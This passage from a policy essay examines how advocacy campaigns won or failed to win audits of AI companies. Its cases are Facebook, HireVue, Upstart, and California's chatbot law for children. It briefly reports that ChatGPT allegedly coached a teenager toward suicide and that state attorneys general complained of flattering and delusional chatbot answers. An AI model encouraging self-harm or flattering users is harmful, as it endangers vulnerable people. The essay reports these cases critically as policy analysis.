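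Although this was a second-party audit, it was critical of Facebook. The final report, from July 2020, called the company's decision on posts by President Trump a "devastating" setback, according to an article on the news site Protocol cited by the AI Now Institute. The report was probably harder to soften because Facebook had promised to publish the findings and the groups that had demanded the audit were waiting to read them.

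However, the auditors couldn't make the company follow their advice. Meta set up a civil rights team and published a progress report in November 2021. In April 2022, Protocol ran an article headlined "One Year in, Meta's Civil Rights Team Still Needs a Win".

Advertisers boycotted Facebook in July 2020, the month the audit's final report came out. The boycott can't have caused the audit, which began two years earlier, but it may have affected how the company responded. Civil rights groups had also sued over housing and job advertisements and won changes in a 2019 settlement. The boycott and the settlement make it hard to tell which of Facebook's changes came from the audit.

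### HireVue's facial analysis

In 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a complaint asking the FTC to intervene against HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants partly by analysing their faces in video interviews. HireVue instead hired ORCAA to conduct an audit, and in January 2021 it announced the results and the end of its facial analysis.

Announcing the two together helped HireVue. It publicised ORCAA's review as good news about its fairness in general, though the review covered only one type of assessment. Critics objected that readers would take it for a broad review, and the non-disclosure agreement made the review hard to check.

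HireVue dropped facial analysis, as EPIC wanted, but EPIC had no say in who audited the company or what the audit covered. It also isn't clear how much EPIC influenced the decision. Illinois had begun to regulate AI analysis of video interviews in January 2020, and facial analysis had become an embarrassment that HireVue could remove while keeping the rest of its product.

### Upstart's lending model

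The Student Borrower Protection Center published a test of Upstart, an online lender, in early 2020. It compared hypothetical applicants who differed only in the college they had attended, and found that Upstart quoted higher prices to a graduate of a historically Black university. Upstart disputed the method, but by the end of the year it had agreed with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to have the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model and report publicly.

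These are the best terms in the table for the campaigners, who helped choose the auditor and got results that anyone could read. The monitor looked for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that would treat Black applicants more equally and still predict repayment about as well. It identified one, but Upstart would not adopt it, and the final report in 2024 recorded that the parties still disagreed.

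Better measurement might not have settled this. Suppose the alternative model raises the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.78 to 0.86, while the share of loans that go unpaid rises from 5% to 5.2%. On $1 billion of loans, the extra losses could be about $2 million. A campaigner may find that acceptable, while the lender may call the new model less accurate. The auditor can measure both effects but has no authority to decide how much accuracy the lender should give up. Campaigners could avoid part of this problem by agreeing with the lender on a maximum loss before the auditor starts looking for alternatives.

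### A bargain over chatbots

Common Sense Media first tried legislation, sponsoring a California bill in 2025 that would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual conversations. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, and the group blamed industry lobbying in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

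OpenAI was also under pressure. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. By March 2026, at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, according to EPIC (2026).

Both sides then prepared California ballot measures. OpenAI's largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from using some AI systems (CalMatters, 2026). If both had passed, the one with more votes would have won. On 9 January 2026 the two organisations merged their proposals. Common Sense Media (2026) called the result "the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation".

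The joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), required independent audits of whether companies followed its child-safety rules. But Common Sense Media gave up a provision in its own measure that would have let families sue, and the joint measure left enforcement to the state's attorney general, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

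Other advocates objected to the bargain. Common Cause (2026) and its allies argued in a letter to legislators that the measure would exempt AI companies from consumer protections that already applied to them. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* also reported complaints that the measure's own protections were too weak.

On 12 February two other groups, Encode AI and Fairplay, welcomed OpenAI's decision not to go ahead. "We cannot have industry writing its own rules when it comes to protecting kids," they said in a joint statement (Fairplay, 2026). In March, EPIC and others wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely.

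### What became of the audits

California's legislators took over much of the plan. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, describes the new bill as an attempt to build on the abandoned measure. Common Sense Media supported this effort in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026), citing its own research on harm to children.

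A coalition of business groups led by CalChamber (2026), California's chamber of commerce, opposed the audit clause, arguing that there were too few AI auditors and that audits could expose sensitive business information. It also argued that "severe" emotional harm was too subjective to judge because children differ so much. A shortage of auditors would be less of a problem if the audits started later, and the final law does give the market more time to supply them.

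OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon took part in the sometimes tense negotiations over California's chatbot bill (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Newsom signed the bill, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September with OpenAI's support (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

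The audit terms had changed a good deal by then. The last column below follows the signed text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| | Joint ballot measure, January | Bill in late June | Signed law, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every year | By January 2029, then every two years |
| Who sees the results | The attorney general | The attorney general, who could share reports with researchers and would publish a yearly overview | The attorney general and the public get summaries; the attorney general can request a full report "for cause" |
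| Can families sue under it? | No | Yes | Yes, for actual harm |

Families therefore regained a right to sue, but the audits became less frequent and less open. Families can sue only over the product's safeguards, such as the crisis protocol, and not over a skipped audit. Only public prosecutors can act on a skipped audit, and they can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of the law and $15,000 for an intentional one.

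The company hires the auditor, so these will again be second-party audits. They will mainly be governance audits, because the auditor must describe the company's policies, internal controls and the tests it ran on its safeguards. The auditor is entitled to the documents needed to do this, but the company may restrict note-taking and require that the documents be read on its premises. The law doesn't give the auditor a right to test the chatbot directly, and an auditor could comply without ever trying it from a 13-year-old's account.

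The law contains two versions of the audit section. The longer one bars companies from tying the auditor's fee to the result and requires the lead auditor to certify the findings under penalty of perjury. But it applies only if AB 1405, the act creating California's register of AI auditors, isn't in effect by January 2027. AB 1405 has since become law, so the shorter version should apply, and auditors' independence will depend largely on AB 1405's rules. Registration doesn't start until January 2029, which is also the deadline for the first chatbot audits, so some companies may finish theirs before their auditors have to register.

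Many companies will not need an audit for years, if ever. Those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, which probably covers many of the specialised companion apps that first worried child-safety groups. A company that keeps children off its service is exempt too, but Eichen and Leong point out in *Adam's Law* (2026) that it must still check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Forlini slightly overstates this exemption in reporting that Anthropic negotiated its way out of the law because it doesn't allow users under 18.

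The rules for the product take effect sooner, so parents may notice changes long before they can read an audit summary. From July 2027, a chatbot open to children must by default switch off its memory of past conversations and limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also take reasonable measures to avoid expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging emotional reliance.

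Common Sense Media deserves some of the credit for the audit clause, because the measure it wrote included annual audits. But the company agreed to them while facing lawsuits from families and a rival ballot measure that might have passed. Attorneys general from 42 states had also written to several AI developers about flattering and delusional answers. The pressure was unusually strong, and no company has yet had to hire an auditor as a result.

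### Bans without audits

Some campaigners want a ban instead of an audit. Civil liberties groups have pressed American cities to stop their police using face recognition, and by June 2023 at least 17 localities had banned it, according to Schwartz and Brookman. Elected officials could forbid their own police forces to use the product, so campaigners had to persuade them rather than get an auditor inside a company.

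Tests such as Gender Shades, which found unequal errors in face-analysis software, gave the campaigners useful evidence. But many campaigners would have objected even to error-free software, because the police could use it to follow everyone more reliably. An audit that led the vendor to fix its error rates would have addressed only part of their complaint, and might have made the product easier to sell.

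A city's ban also applies only within the city and may leave shops and landlords free to use the same software, whereas a vendor that improves its product after an audit improves it for every customer.

### What chosen cases cannot show

A campaigner can't tell from any of this how likely pressure is to work. Suppose advocacy groups ran 200 campaigns against AI companies. A writer looking for four success stories could pick the same four whether ten of those campaigns led to an outside audit (a 5% success rate) or 100 did (50%).

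Failed attempts are harder to find than successful ones because an unanswered complaint or a fruitless meeting rarely makes the news. Schwartz and Brookman do note that Amazon and Clearview AI refused for years to submit their face recognition software to NIST's tests, although Clearview eventually did. They also mention a voluntary civil rights audit at Google, which civil rights advocates dismissed as performative and short on detail. They concluded in 2023 that companies had very little incentive to accept audits voluntarily, even after repeated bad publicity.

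Even an accurate success rate wouldn't show that campaigns caused the audits. If 30% of targeted companies accepted an audit and 20% of similar companies did so without a campaign, the campaigns might explain only ten of the 30 percentage points. Real companies would be harder to compare, because campaigners tend to choose large, famous ones, which can afford audits and may have other reasons to want them.

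A researcher could do better by listing every complaint that advocacy groups file against AI companies over two years, before the outcomes are known, and following each one for three more years. Recording what each group asked for would also help. The HireVue complaint would count as a success if the group wanted to end facial analysis, but not if it wanted an audit that the public could read.

### Whether audits are the wrong demand

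The AI Now Institute thinks campaigners and legislators have put too much faith in audits. Companies object less to audit rules than to bans because they can treat inspecting and documenting a product as an ordinary business expense and don't have to stop selling it. The institute fears that audits are displacing measures that would require more fundamental changes, including to companies' business models.

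The institute also objects that auditors usually take the product's existence for granted. It cites two critics, Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who worry that this kind of work stops people from asking whether a system would be just even if it worked perfectly. For example, hiring software could have an impact ratio of 1 and still analyze every applicant's face.

Another complaint is that outside researchers, and sometimes the people a system has harmed, have to find faults created by a company with far more money. Inviting those people to take part in an audit may make it look more legitimate without giving them any control over the result.

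The institute sees some promise in making companies disclose how they manage their systems. Over broad audits, it favours inspections in which a regulator checks whether a company broke a particular rule, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithm.

California's ballot measure fits the institute's warning. The joint version kept the audits but dropped families' right to sue, and its critics thought it protected OpenAI more than children. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns that third-party assessment in general could "do more to protect AI companies than people" if lawmakers design it badly.

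But campaigners don't always have to choose, because the signed law includes product restrictions, audits and a right to sue. Consumer Reports recommends roughly this combination. Schwartz and Brookman would ban uses that are too dangerous to manage, let people go to court to challenge decisions made about them, and add audits for risks where a ban is too blunt. Lawsuits usually come after somebody has been hurt, but an audit might find the fault earlier. Their conditions for audits include public results and a regulator that can enforce clear legal standards. Adam's Law only partly meets the first condition, because the public will get a high-level summary.

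Groups that use audits as evidence also reply that a lawsuit or a campaign for a ban has to show that something is wrong, and that a test is often the best way to do it. The Student Borrower Protection Center's comparison of loan prices led Upstart to negotiate, and the monitor's public reports then gave critics a specific alternative model to argue for. Without those reports, critics could only have said that the lender should be fairer.

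The institute's argument seems strongest against campaigns that drop another demand in exchange for an audit the company controls. It is weaker against tests that campaigners run themselves, which take time but require no concessions to the company. A group offered an audit during negotiations should therefore ask what it would have to give up. It should also ask for a say in choosing the auditor, as Upstart's critics had, and get the company to agree in advance what it will do if the result is bad.
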